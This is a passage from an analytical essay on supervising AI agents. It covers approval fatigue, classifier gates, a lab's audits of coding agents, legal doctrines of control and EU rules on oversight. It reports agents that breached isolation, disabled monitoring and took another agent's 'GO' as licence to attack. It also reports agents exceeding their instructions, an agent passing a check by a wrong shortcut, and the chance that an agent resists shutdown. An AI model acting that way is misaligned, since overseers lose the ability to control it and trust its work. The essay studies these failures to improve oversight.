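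OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This may help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its competitors. But the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*), and a problem that every lab already knows about is easier to foresee. Bonta described the attack as one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI's technical report instead attributes the attack to a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. That explanation is harder to maintain for the message board, because OpenAI's staff had seen it in both May and June.

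More monitoring may not fully solve the problem either. Boone reports that the complaint cites two later disclosures by OpenAI. In October, the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

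## People supervising agents at work

In July, OpenAI's staff didn't know what their agents were doing. Most people who use agents at work can watch them much more closely, because the agent runs on their own screen, often asks before it acts, and delivers its results the same day. Supervision still often fails, even though these conditions should make it easier.

### A laboratory that looks for its agents' mistakes

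The computational biology laboratory in Passi and Singh's fieldwork is a favourable place to supervise agents, because finding mistakes is the staff's job and they usually know what the answer should be. Its biologists and computer scientists test how well agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do ordinary lab work. They write a task, run the agents on it under fixed conditions, and then study the outputs and logs.

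In one task, an agent had to measure how an LED light affected the movement of fruit flies. It was supposed to average each fly's speed with the light on and with the light off, and then average the results over all the flies. Its answer fell within the team's tolerance, so it passed. The researchers didn't discover that the agent had used a single fly to stand in for the whole group until they reviewed its steps.

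In an invented example, five flies move at 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 millimetres per second, so their mean speed is 10, which is also the speed of the third fly. An agent that copies the third fly's data five times gets the right answer, while one that copies the first fly's gets 4. The laboratory had a known answer, but comparing the agent's result with it did not reveal the mistake. A scientist doing new research has no such answer and would have to study the agent's steps every time. Asking the agent to explain itself is a poor substitute because, as Passi and Singh warn, such explanations can be wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

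The team's lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, also showed them a quick way to monitor an analysis. The agent had to label each video frame according to whether a fly's leg was on the ground or swinging. A walking fly alternates its left and right legs, so Ryo can tell at a glance that something has already gone wrong if a plot of the two legs doesn't show them moving in opposition.

But the plot doesn't show every error. Python numbers frames from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame. The code runs without an error message and the plot still looks plausible. If a step lasts 20 frames and the leg lands once and lifts once in that time, the shift makes two of the 20 labels wrong. Passi and Singh present this as a case of real-time monitoring, but the team doesn't watch its agents continuously, so the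 case is better evidence about what a supervisor should look at than about whether she could spot the problem in time.

The team steered its agents through prompts. A minimal prompt contained the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and helper functions. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test. In a small experiment, Ryo found that the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt but used more computation with the maximal one.

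Outside a test, it is fine for the prompt to contain half the solution, but somebody has to write it, and a person who spells out every step has already done much of the work. She also has to know what to spell out. Telling the agent to average each fly separately would probably have prevented the first mistake, but that instruction is easiest to think of after an audit has found the problem.

### Approving without reading

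Most users can't spend this long on each run, and many have supervised their agents through approval gates instead. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, normally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe how repeated requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. To judge a request properly, a user has to remember the agent's plan and what it has done so far, and foresee what the action might affect, while also trying to get her own work done. When most requests are routine, people judge them quickly and by habit, and don't easily switch to careful thinking when an unusual one appears.

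Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click by reflex, but the approval rate alone can't show this. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, someone who reads every prompt and rejects only the dangerous commands will approve 99.9%.

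The same assumption helps explain why people stop reading. A developer who gets 200 prompts a day and spends 30 seconds on each will read for an hour and forty minutes a day. Over a five-day week, she will read for more than eight hours to find one dangerous command. Like the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model, she may conclude that checking isn't worth her time.

A better way to measure attention is to plant something for people to catch. Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment. During each session, one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automatic classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block an action. The published figures imply these results:

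| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. Together they would have caught 89.6%, so the testers added almost nothing. Of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, the testers rejected only 6, or about 5%, which is lower than their overall rate.

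The testers had no stake in the code, and a developer might look harder at a command that could delete her own company's data. The experiment also doesn't show whether testers missed dangerous commands because they didn't read them or because they didn't recognise the danger. But they caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People don't forget within one session what a dangerous command looks like, so fatigue is the most likely explanation, unless the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who had clicked fastest from the start.

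Many users had already removed some of the approval gates. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. A company that counts the gates in its software could therefore greatly overestimate how often people use them. Reid and colleagues point out that this kind of overload can go unnoticed for a long time before anything fails.

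Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Part of the reason may be that a plan contains more to disagree with, and that users know what they want better than they know what a command does. A rejected plan also isn't necessarily dangerous. Still, the difference suggests that people pay more attention when they get fewer requests and each concerns a decision they understand.

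### Replacing the person at the gate

Anthropic responded by using the classifier for most of these approvals. In auto mode, which became the default for many users in August, the classifier lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for another route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may also have differed in the kind of work they did.

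In the earlier tests, the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a set of changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

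Consent is even harder to establish when one agent delegates to another. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but inside a sub-agent, the orchestrator's instruction takes the place of the user's message. Any instruction from the orchestrator therefore looks as if a person had authorised it. In the OpenAI incident, an agent made a similar mistake when it took another agent's "GO" as permission to attack. Anthropic checks the task when the orchestrator hands it over, while it is still clear that an agent chose it. When the sub-agent finishes, a second check covers everything it did before its results go back to the orchestrator. The first check can block the task, but the second only adds a warning for the orchestrator.

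### What supervisors forget

A break may restore a tired reviewer's attention, but not skills she has lost. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", building on an irony that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more work an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets, yet she must take over in the rare cases the system can't handle, which are often the hardest.

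The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but brain connectivity doesn't measure how well somebody catches an agent's errors. A more relevant study found that experienced developers took shortcuts when overseeing coding agents, such as trusting that an agent would follow its stated plan or assuming that code was correct because it passed its tests. It doesn't show whether they used to supervise better.

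An experiment by Nishant Balepur and colleagues comes closer to measuring a loss. According to the summary in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026), people completed more of a programming task with an agent but understood the code less well. When they later had to extend the program without the agent, most of their advantage disappeared. Someone who doesn't understand a program will find it hard to judge an agent's changes to it. However, the experiment concerns understanding of one program, whereas Bainbridge's irony also covers general skills that fade over years.

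One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas the user has to authorise an agent's actions while it carries out a plan with many steps. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn which actions deserve attention. The rejected plans suggest that people are already selective to some extent.

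Mitchell and colleagues also worry that careless approval could make future agents worse. Developers commonly train models on human feedback. If they treat approval as a sign that an action was good, they may teach agents to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers approved 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, so a developer who relied on their approvals would have labelled 86% of those commands as good. Mitchell and colleagues don't claim to have observed this feedback loop.

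Some of their remedies address fatigue, such as enforced breaks, shifts, and reviewing related actions together. Others are meant to preserve skill, such as having people regularly do the task without AI. Employers can also plant known errors in an agent's work, much as in Anthropic's experiment, and give reviewers who miss them a rest or more training. This would reveal poor supervision before a real error gets through. But it is also workplace surveillance, and reviewers might learn to look for the planted errors and neglect other kinds.

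### How much attention agents take at Anthropic

Supervising agents can become a large part of a job. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical staff half the working week. One employee described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

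*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) takes its title from that quotation. It also reports that the share of employees' interactive Claude sessions devoted to "meta-work", which includes monitoring agents and building tools that show what they are doing, rose from 10% to 22%. These are shares of sessions, so they don't show how much of their time staff spend managing agents.

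Agents spent 80% of their session time waiting for a person. In the terms of fan-out research, the staff were running more agents than they could keep busy. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the report doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It matters even less for control, since an agent can't do anything harmful while it waits for an answer. The danger is that people who see the waiting as waste will answer faster without reading more.

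Anthropic's hiring may make it harder to replace people who can judge an agent's work. The share of junior employees in technical departments fell from 21% in early 2025 to 14%, and their share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. Hiring managers now put more emphasis on autonomy and judgment relative to technical expertise. But a supervisor needs technical expertise to judge whether an agent's code is right, and many people acquire that expertise in junior jobs.

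### An operator who could not read the code

The operator in Ferris and Bonilla's case study had no formal training in software engineering, but she used coding agents to build a platform that handled scheduling, payroll and note-taking support for a healthcare practice. She couldn't have written it herself or reviewed all of its code. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and compared her account with project records covering six months.

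For each new feature, the operator described what she wanted and approved or revised the agent's proposed approach. The agent wrote the code and ran it through the project's tests. A separate agent, which hadn't seen the conversation behind the code, then reviewed it. Next, the change went to a private copy of the platform, where she could try it out. It reached the real platform only if she approved it.

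She also decided what the agents would remember. The main coding agent began every session by reading a rulebook of lessons from earlier work. Agents could propose new lessons, but she chose which ones to keep. Her review mattered because a bad rule would affect every later session, not just one program as a bad line of code would. Claudius had nobody reviewing what it remembered when voters persuaded it that it had a new CEO.

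The system's design and file permissions kept the agents from reaching production data, the real records the practice relied on. This protection didn't depend on anyone reading a prompt carefully. Ferris and Bonilla call the whole arrangement asymmetric delegation, in which the operator delegated the programming and most of the technical review but kept the authority to make consequential changes.

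Engineers have given up line-by-line inspection before. When FORTRAN compilers began translating people's instructions into machine code in the 1950s, checking every machine instruction became less practical, and engineers eventually turned to test suites and mathematical proofs that the translation was correct. Ferris and Bonilla recognise that the comparison has limits, because a FORTRAN compiler doesn't have to guess what a vague request means and can't rewrite the tests that are supposed to check it.

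### Checking the checkers

The operator had to decide how far to trust her tests and reviewing agents. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told Ferris and Bonilla. She had failures recreated on purpose to see whether the tests would catch them. For difficult decisions, she could ask models from several companies the same question without letting them see each other's answers. This gave some protection against blind spots that her usual reviewers might have shared with the agent that wrote the code, since they came from the same model family.

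Some checks misled her anyway. Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had run, but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running without reporting a failure. One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had produced a result. If 15 of 20 checks passed and the other five never ran, such a report would show a pass rate of 100%.

In the most serious incident, a monitor mistook legitimate long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform. The operator's approval gate covered new changes, but a monitor that was already running could start a repair by itself.

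She had been able to judge a page or a payroll workflow by trying it, but for backups and audits she depended on what software reported about other software. To rely on such a report, she needed to know whether the check had tested the outcome itself, whether it had run, and whether missing results would be visible. She also had to limit what the check could do if it was wrong. She could do all this without reading the platform's code, but it took a kind of expertise that she gained largely through failures.

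The arrangement let her run a platform she couldn't have built alone while keeping the final decision on every change. Ferris and Bonilla found that the checks it produced covered 69 of the 84 items on four outside lists of security concerns and rules. Nobody had consulted these lists when creating the checks, but the lists were public and the underlying AI models may well have learned them in training. An item counted as covered if a relevant check existed, whether or not the check worked.

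A study of one operator and one platform can show that this way of working is possible, but not how often it succeeds. The operator had helped design the process she described, and the study had no comparison group. Ferris and Bonilla don't claim that her method reduced defects or made the platform secure. In a broader study of coding sessions, Anthropic found that people in every major occupation succeeded at nearly the same rate as software engineers. But the evidence of success in that study included passing tests, which the operator had learned not to take at face value.

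### Controlling the flock through the dog

The operator controlled the platform without following everything her agents did, which raises an objection to requiring effective control over each agent. A shepherd working with a dog doesn't direct any particular sheep, and may not know why one went left and another right, but if the flock reaches the right field, it seems odd to deny that she controls it. Perhaps a person who supervises agents through an orchestrator likewise needs control only over the group as a whole.

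*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) supports this view. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and holds that people can have it without directly controlling AI systems. A person can also lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. For example, if one sub-agent misreads a request but the company still pays the right refunds, the company has kept control of what it cares about.

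Their definition also requires that the person can change the goal and has a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. She must have enough different responses to deal with whatever might get in the way, and the goals of the system's parts must fit hers well enough. A shepherd meets these conditions partly because she can see the flock for herself and call the dog back, whereas the head of support has only the orchestrator's description of the agents in her daily email.

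Limits on what each agent can do make the objection much stronger. In the refund example, suppose the software caps every refund at €50 and the sub-agents get 2% of the 10,000 requests wrong. The company loses at most €10,000, whichever sub-agents make the mistakes. It can decide in advance whether that loss is acceptable, and doesn't need to supervise each sub-agent. The operator could leave the programming to her agents for similar reasons. They worked on a separate copy, couldn't touch the real data, and had to pass a known checkpoint before anything went live.

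Without such limits, one agent can ruin the result for all the others. Suppose each of the twenty sub-agents can permanently delete the order database, and each has an independent 1% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The agents' average performance would look excellent until the deletion. The shepherd can wait until she sees a sheep stray because she can usually fetch it back, but a supervisor who waits until the database is deleted is too late to recover it.

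In the OpenAI incident, no individual agent mattered much to the evaluation's result, so supervising the evaluation as a whole might have been enough if the agents had stayed isolated. But control over the group depended on limits that applied to every agent, and once the agents got past those limits, hundreds could copy what one of them had found.

A checkpoint is useful only if it measures the right thing. The operator's backup monitors recorded the steps of a process but didn't count backups. The laboratory's known answer was also a checkpoint, and an agent passed it with the wrong method. That might be acceptable if the lab needed only the one average, but not if the scientists plan to use the same method on the next group of flies, because the stand-in may then be a fly that moves at half the usual speed.

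Good overall results also don't help a customer whose valid claim was rejected by a sub-agent, even if the other 9,999 decisions were correct. She needs a person who can find out what happened to her claim and reverse the decision. The company can provide that without watching all twenty sub-agents, but it has to keep a record of what each one did and give somebody the time and authority to correct mistakes.

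## Three legal tests of who is in charge

The law has no single test for whether being at the top of a chain of command makes someone the authority. Agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, requires only the right to control the agent. If a sub-agent wrongly rejects a customer's claim, the customer can sue the company, and proving that nobody was watching the sub-agent does little to help the company. International criminal law requires control that exists in practice, so a general whose soldiers commit murder may go free if he had no means of stopping or punishing them. The European Union's AI Act lists what an overseer must be able to do.

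### The right to control an agent

American lawyers usually take their definition of agency from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of the common law. Under that definition, one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control, and the agent agrees to do so. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses this definition to examine AI. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes a passage from the *Restatement* with the more exact phrase "right of control". The right counts whether or not anyone uses it. A shop owner who spends August at the beach still has to pay for the stock that her manager orders within the limits of his job.

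An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said and done, and whatever is necessary or incidental to that. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail website from a $100,000 investment. The instruction doesn't specify the website, the products or the advertising. An agent that fills these gaps sensibly is acting with authority, even though the user steered none of its choices. If the gaps are too large, the agent may have a duty to ask.

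A principal can also be liable for an act beyond the agent's actual authority if the principal gave an outsider good reason to believe the agent was allowed to act. Lawyers call this apparent authority. Suppose a refund agent writes from the company's official address and promises a customer ninety days to return a coat, when the real limit is thirty. The customer has a good argument that the company must keep the promise.

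Something similar happened to Air Canada, whose customer-service software promised a passenger a price the airline didn't want to offer. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable, but on the basis of careless misinformation rather than agency law. Strictly speaking, agency law doesn't apply to software, because only a person or a body with legal capacity, such as a company, can be an agent. Kolt uses agency law as a guide to problems and possible rules, and Desai and Riedl similarly treat it as a list of harms to avoid.

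### Sub-agents and the consent of the principal

By default, an agent may not appoint a sub-agent. Kolt gives two exceptions: when the agent reasonably believes that the principal consents, and when the agent has to protect the principal's interests in an emergency and can't reach the principal.

In the refund example, the head of support knew that the orchestrator would start twenty sub-agents, so she consented to those. If sub-agent seven fell behind and started five helpers of its own, her consent to the helpers would be doubtful. Neither exception fits PHASEONE, the agent that handed out work on the message board in the OpenAI incident, because OpenAI had not agreed to this delegation and impossible test questions are not an emergency.

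An agent who appoints a sub-agent must answer to the principal for what the sub-agent does. This works among people because a contractor who hires a careless subcontractor can lose money or a licence. An AI orchestrator has no money or licence to lose. The intermediate agents in a chain of AI agents therefore can't be held responsible, so responsibility has to fall on the people and companies that built, deployed or used them.

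Kolt also asks whom a sub-agent should inform of problems. If it has to tell only the agent that appointed it, the person at the top may know far less than the orchestrator. The head of support with her daily email is in this position. A duty to inform her directly would help only if somebody built a channel for it and she had time to read the messages.

### Why the usual remedies may fail

Principals have long relied on incentives, monitoring and penalties to control agents. Kolt expects all three to work poorly on AI agents. An AI agent doesn't necessarily care about a bonus or fear a fine. Developers could perhaps build one that cared about its own money, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Incentives also don't address failures caused by incompetence rather than disloyalty.

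Monitoring is difficult because the agents are fast and numerous, and because people have to check systems meant to outperform people, which Kolt, quoting three other legal scholars, calls a tautological challenge. Other AI agents could do the checking, but they can fail in similar ways. A principal can penalize a human agent by revoking the agent's authority, but shutting down an AI agent may be expensive if a business depends on it, and the AI agent might resist.

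Desai and Riedl are more optimistic about monitoring and prevention because AI agents are software. An agent usually acts through an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another, and the receiving program can reject them. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain has worried about an agent that orders a thousand pizzas, but the pizza chain's server could reject any order above fifty.

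This works well against harms that someone can describe in advance, but less well when each request looks acceptable and the harm comes from the pattern. A fraudster who collects two hundred refunds of €50 never exceeds a cap of €50. OpenAI's agents also got around the technical limits that were meant to isolate them.

When an agent injures someone, courts often consider how much control the principal had over the agent's work. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who warns that if less control means less liability, the operator of an AI system can protect itself by not controlling it. Kolt would instead consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to compensate for it.

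The *Restatement* has another rule that avoids Oliver's problem. A principal is liable for harm caused by its own negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. Under a similar rule for AI, a company that gave its head of support one email a day could not use her ignorance as a defence, because the email would be evidence of the company's negligence. The rule covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits agents whose behaviour is so hard to predict. Foreseeability is also in dispute in California's suit against OpenAI.

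### Command responsibility and the power to prevent or punish

Judges examine a superior's actual control more closely under command responsibility, a doctrine of international criminal law, than they examine a principal's under agency law. This is because the superior risks prison for crimes that subordinates committed, while the principal usually risks only financial liability.

The leading case concerns Čelebići, a prison camp in Bosnia where guards murdered and tortured detainees in 1992. Zdravko Mucić argued that no document had appointed him commander of the camp. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, or ICTY (2001), rejected this argument on appeal. The test was whether he had effective control over the guards, meaning the "material ability to prevent and punish" their crimes. He had arranged transfers of detainees, decided whom to release and controlled the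 guards. His defence had also claimed that discipline was far better when he was there.

Formal rank still counts as evidence. A court may presume that a person with legal power over subordinates has effective control, until someone proves otherwise. But in a later judgment that the Case Matrix Network reproduces, the judges stressed that the prosecution must still prove effective control. Courts also consider whether subordinates followed the superior's orders, which an organisation chart doesn't show.

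Another defendant, Zejnil Delalić, had commanded a tactical group of the Bosnian army. The prosecution appealed against his acquittal, arguing that influence over the camp should be enough. The judges accepted indirect as well as direct subordination, but not mere influence, according to IWPR, a news organisation that covered the tribunal. *Effective control v. substantial influence*, an extract published by the tribunal's successor court, the IRMCT, states that even "substantial influence" is insufficient without the ability to prevent or punish.

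PHASEONE would be classed with Delalić, because it influenced other agents but couldn't dismiss them. OpenAI's staff could stop the runs, so they had effective control in the tribunal's sense even while they knew nothing about the attack. The judges treat what a superior knew as a separate question. Passi and Singh would disagree that the staff had effective control, because they count knowledge and observation among the conditions of effective oversight.

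The legal test is also less demanding about when a superior must be able to act. The power to punish a crime afterwards can be enough, and sometimes a superior need only be able to report it to the authorities. That makes sense for soldiers, since the prospect of punishment may deter them, but much less sense for AI agents, for the reasons Kolt gives. If the test were adapted to AI agents, it would have to depend almost entirely on the power to prevent the act.

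### Bemba, the remote commander

Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, states the doctrine as a series of conditions. The forces that committed the crimes must have been under the commander's effective command and control, or effective authority and control, and the crimes must have resulted from the commander's failure to control those forces properly. *Prosecutor v. Bemba*, in International Law Reports, gives the remaining conditions. The commander must have known about the crimes or, in the circumstances, should have known, and must have failed to take "all necessary and reasonable measures" to prevent or repress them or to submit the matter to the authorities. The knowledge condition is stricter for civilian superiors, who must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

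Jean-Pierre Bemba led a Congolese armed movement, the MLC, and sent its troops into the neighbouring Central African Republic in 2002. They murdered, raped and pillaged. The court convicted him in 2016, and the appeal judges acquitted him two years later by three votes to two. They found that many of the crimes in the conviction were outside the charges, which left one murder, the rape of twenty people and five acts of pillage. The remaining question in the appeal was whether he had done enough about these crimes.

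According to the ICC's appeal judgment (2018), Bemba had set up inquiries, spoken to his troops, written to a United Nations representative and had some soldiers tried. The trial judges considered this inadequate. One inquiry didn't question suspects about murder or pursue reports of rape, and it led to trials of only seven soldiers, for pillaging small items and sums of money. Another apparently interviewed no soldiers. In a third, armed MLC soldiers walked among the people giving evidence. The trial judges thought that Bemba mainly wanted to protect the movement's image. They said he could, for example, have trained and supervised the troops properly, dismissed offenders, or moved the troops away from civilians.

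Bemba replied that the judges had drawn up this list with hindsight and had given him no chance to explain why some of the measures were impossible. For example, his troops were part of a larger force, so moving them on his own initiative might have exposed them to fire from their allies. According to the ICC's statement on the acquittal, the majority found serious errors in how the trial judges had assessed his motives and the measures open to a "remote commander" with troops in a foreign country.

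Critics objected that this made it too easy for commanders to use distance as an excuse. A contributor to the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* argues that the words "all" and "necessary" imply that much is expected of a commander, and that the majority set quite a low standard. Amnesty International's *Making sense of command responsibility* argues that the judgment leaves several problems with the remote-commander argument unresolved.

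A person at the end of a long chain of AI agents could make an argument much like Bemba's, since she too is far from the events and depends on others' reports. But part of his difficulty was investigating crimes in another country. If a company has kept its agents' records, it can usually open them remotely, so distance is a weaker excuse. Her stronger defence would be that she had too many records to review in the time available.

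### A thousand targets in a day

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 raised this problem on a far larger scale. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds.

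This doesn't mean that a person had 86 seconds to approve each target, because the time available depended on how many people approved targets, when they did so, and what each approval covered. If 25 officers were always on duty and each handled separate targets, each officer had 25 × 86 seconds, or about 36 minutes, per target. Planners may also have approved some targets before the war began, and one approval can cover several targets. But if the same general had to sign off on every strike, he would have had less than 86 seconds for each, even without sleeping. The total doesn't show which of these cases applied.

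One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) that Palantir maintains there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* that Dario Amodei had said a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

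The deaths and the large number of targets are much better established than the cause. Amodei's statement is about formal authority. It doesn't reveal what the approving officer saw, how long the officer had, or whether anyone could have noticed that the target was a school.

Command responsibility only partly fits such a case. An AI system can't commit a crime, so a prosecutor would have to start with a person, such as the officer who approved the strike, and move up to that officer's superiors. Bombing a school by mistake is not automatically a war crime, though attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Neither the United States nor Iran had joined the Rome Statute when the war began.

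Still, Article 28 helps sort the explanations in the press. Ignored warnings would bear on what commanders knew or should have known. If the intelligence was outdated, the question is whether they could have demanded a recent image of each site before a strike. If the problem was reliance on AI, the question is whether a commander could have slowed the pace, added reviewers or taken the system out of use. A commander far from the front could take any of these steps.

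### Evidence that an agent has selected

Even 36 minutes may be of little use if the officer spends them on a misleading file. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) argues that misleading files are likely when agents built on language models combine battlefield data and manage operations. These agents decide which sensors to use and when they have enough information. They interpret conflicting reports, divide a commander's goal into smaller ones, and draw on their memory of earlier cases. Militaries want the agents for these abilities, which also transfer many decisions from people to the agents.

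For example, a radar may measure a vehicle at 45 miles per hour while a camera tracks one at 38. An agent might conclude that both have detected the same vehicle and show a single truck on the map. If there were two, and one was carrying civilians, the officer would have no reason to look for the second.

In her own summary of the paper, Davidovic compares the agent to a police officer who shows a prosecutor the evidence of guilt but leaves out a video that supports the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor brings charges in good faith, but the officer has in effect made the decision. This fits Aghion and Tirole's argument that real authority goes to whoever has the information.

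The problem arguably did not begin with AI, since commanders have always depended on evidence that others selected, and intelligence analysts also leave things out. But human analysts work more slowly, and a commander can ask them why a report is missing. Davidovic argues that nobody can supervise an agent in real time while it processes thousands of data streams, so another AI system would have to help, and the same doubts would apply to that system.

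Her argument is most convincing if the approver can see only what the agent has compiled. An officer who also gets a dated satellite image from a separate source, or a list of schools and hospitals that the agent can't edit, can check the agent's conclusion against it. It is unclear whether an agent selected the evidence before the Minab strike. If the cause was an old record that listed the building as military, a human analyst with the same record could have made the same mistake.

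Annett and Giordano (2026) share the concern. They write in *Losing the Loop* that early AI systems for intelligence and surveillance have already narrowed the options people perceive before any human review begins. They define meaningful human involvement as the sustained ability to "understand, allow, challenge, and/or override" a system's outputs, either at the moment of decision or through authority over the system's design. Read literally, the "and/or" means that someone who can only allow outputs would count as meaningfully involved. They clearly intend more, since they also want operators to question outputs, and they want compulsory checkpoints and decision logs.

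Davidovic thinks her argument leads logically to a ban on such agents in these roles, but she doesn't expect one. She would rather governments stopped treating a nominal human decision as a safeguard, tested the agents much more thoroughly, and stated exactly what humans are still left to judge. For instance, an officer might be able to judge whether a strike is worth the expected harm to bystanders, but not whether the agent has identified the building correctly. An officer required to vouch for both would have to certify something they can't know.

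### What the EU AI Act expects of an overseer

The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't cover targeting. Its rules on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many that select job applicants or evaluate employees. An agent that recommended dismissals, as Luna did at the shop in San Francisco, would probably count as high-risk if it worked in the EU, but a refund agent probably wouldn't.

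Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Paragraph 4 lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". To apply the list to a chain of agents, suppose the orchestrator and its twenty sub-agents sort ten thousand job applications instead of refund requests, and the head of recruitment receives only an email from the orchestrator at six in the evening.

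| Article 14(4) | What the overseer must be able to do | The head of recruitment with one email a day |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions | Training can explain the system's limits, but she can't watch it work |
| (b) | Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Training can warn her, but gives her nothing to check the email against |
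| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Only if the email explains how the agents reached their decisions |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can reverse a rejection if she learns about it before someone else gets the job |
| (e) | Intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure | The agents finished before the email arrived |

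The arrangement fails on (e) and on half of (a), and is doubtful on (c) and (d). A reporting chain from every agent to the head of recruitment doesn't change this. But the list covers only what the system enables her to do, so the system could comply even if she never opened the records or stopped or reversed anything.

The list is close to Passi and Singh's four conditions, but it doesn't specify how much time a person needs. A company could give one recruiter a live view and a stop button, and have them oversee ten thousand decisions a day. One can argue that nobody oversees a system "effectively" at that pace, but the company would have to work out the limit for itself.

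Article 26(2) also requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This rules out a junior employee who understands the system but needs a director's permission to stop it, and also a director who doesn't understand how it works. "Support" is best read as including enough time and colleagues. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, Article 14(5) generally requires at least two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

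The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these duties in most high-risk uses, including recruitment, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until as late as December 2027. Article 14 doesn't mention delegation between agents. It is uncertain whether an overseer can interpret the "output" correctly from the orchestrator's final ranking of the applicants alone, or also needs to see what each sub-agent passed on.

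### Guidance from Singapore and Australia

Other governments have addressed agents more directly, though without binding rules. In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released a voluntary framework for agentic AI. It advises organisations to limit an agent's powers and access before deployment, make people "meaningfully accountable", add technical controls, and inform users of their own responsibilities. It also advises them to choose the points at which a person must approve an action, especially an irreversible or high-stakes one, and to check periodically that this oversight still works. The list in Article 14(4) of the AI Act does not include such a periodic check.

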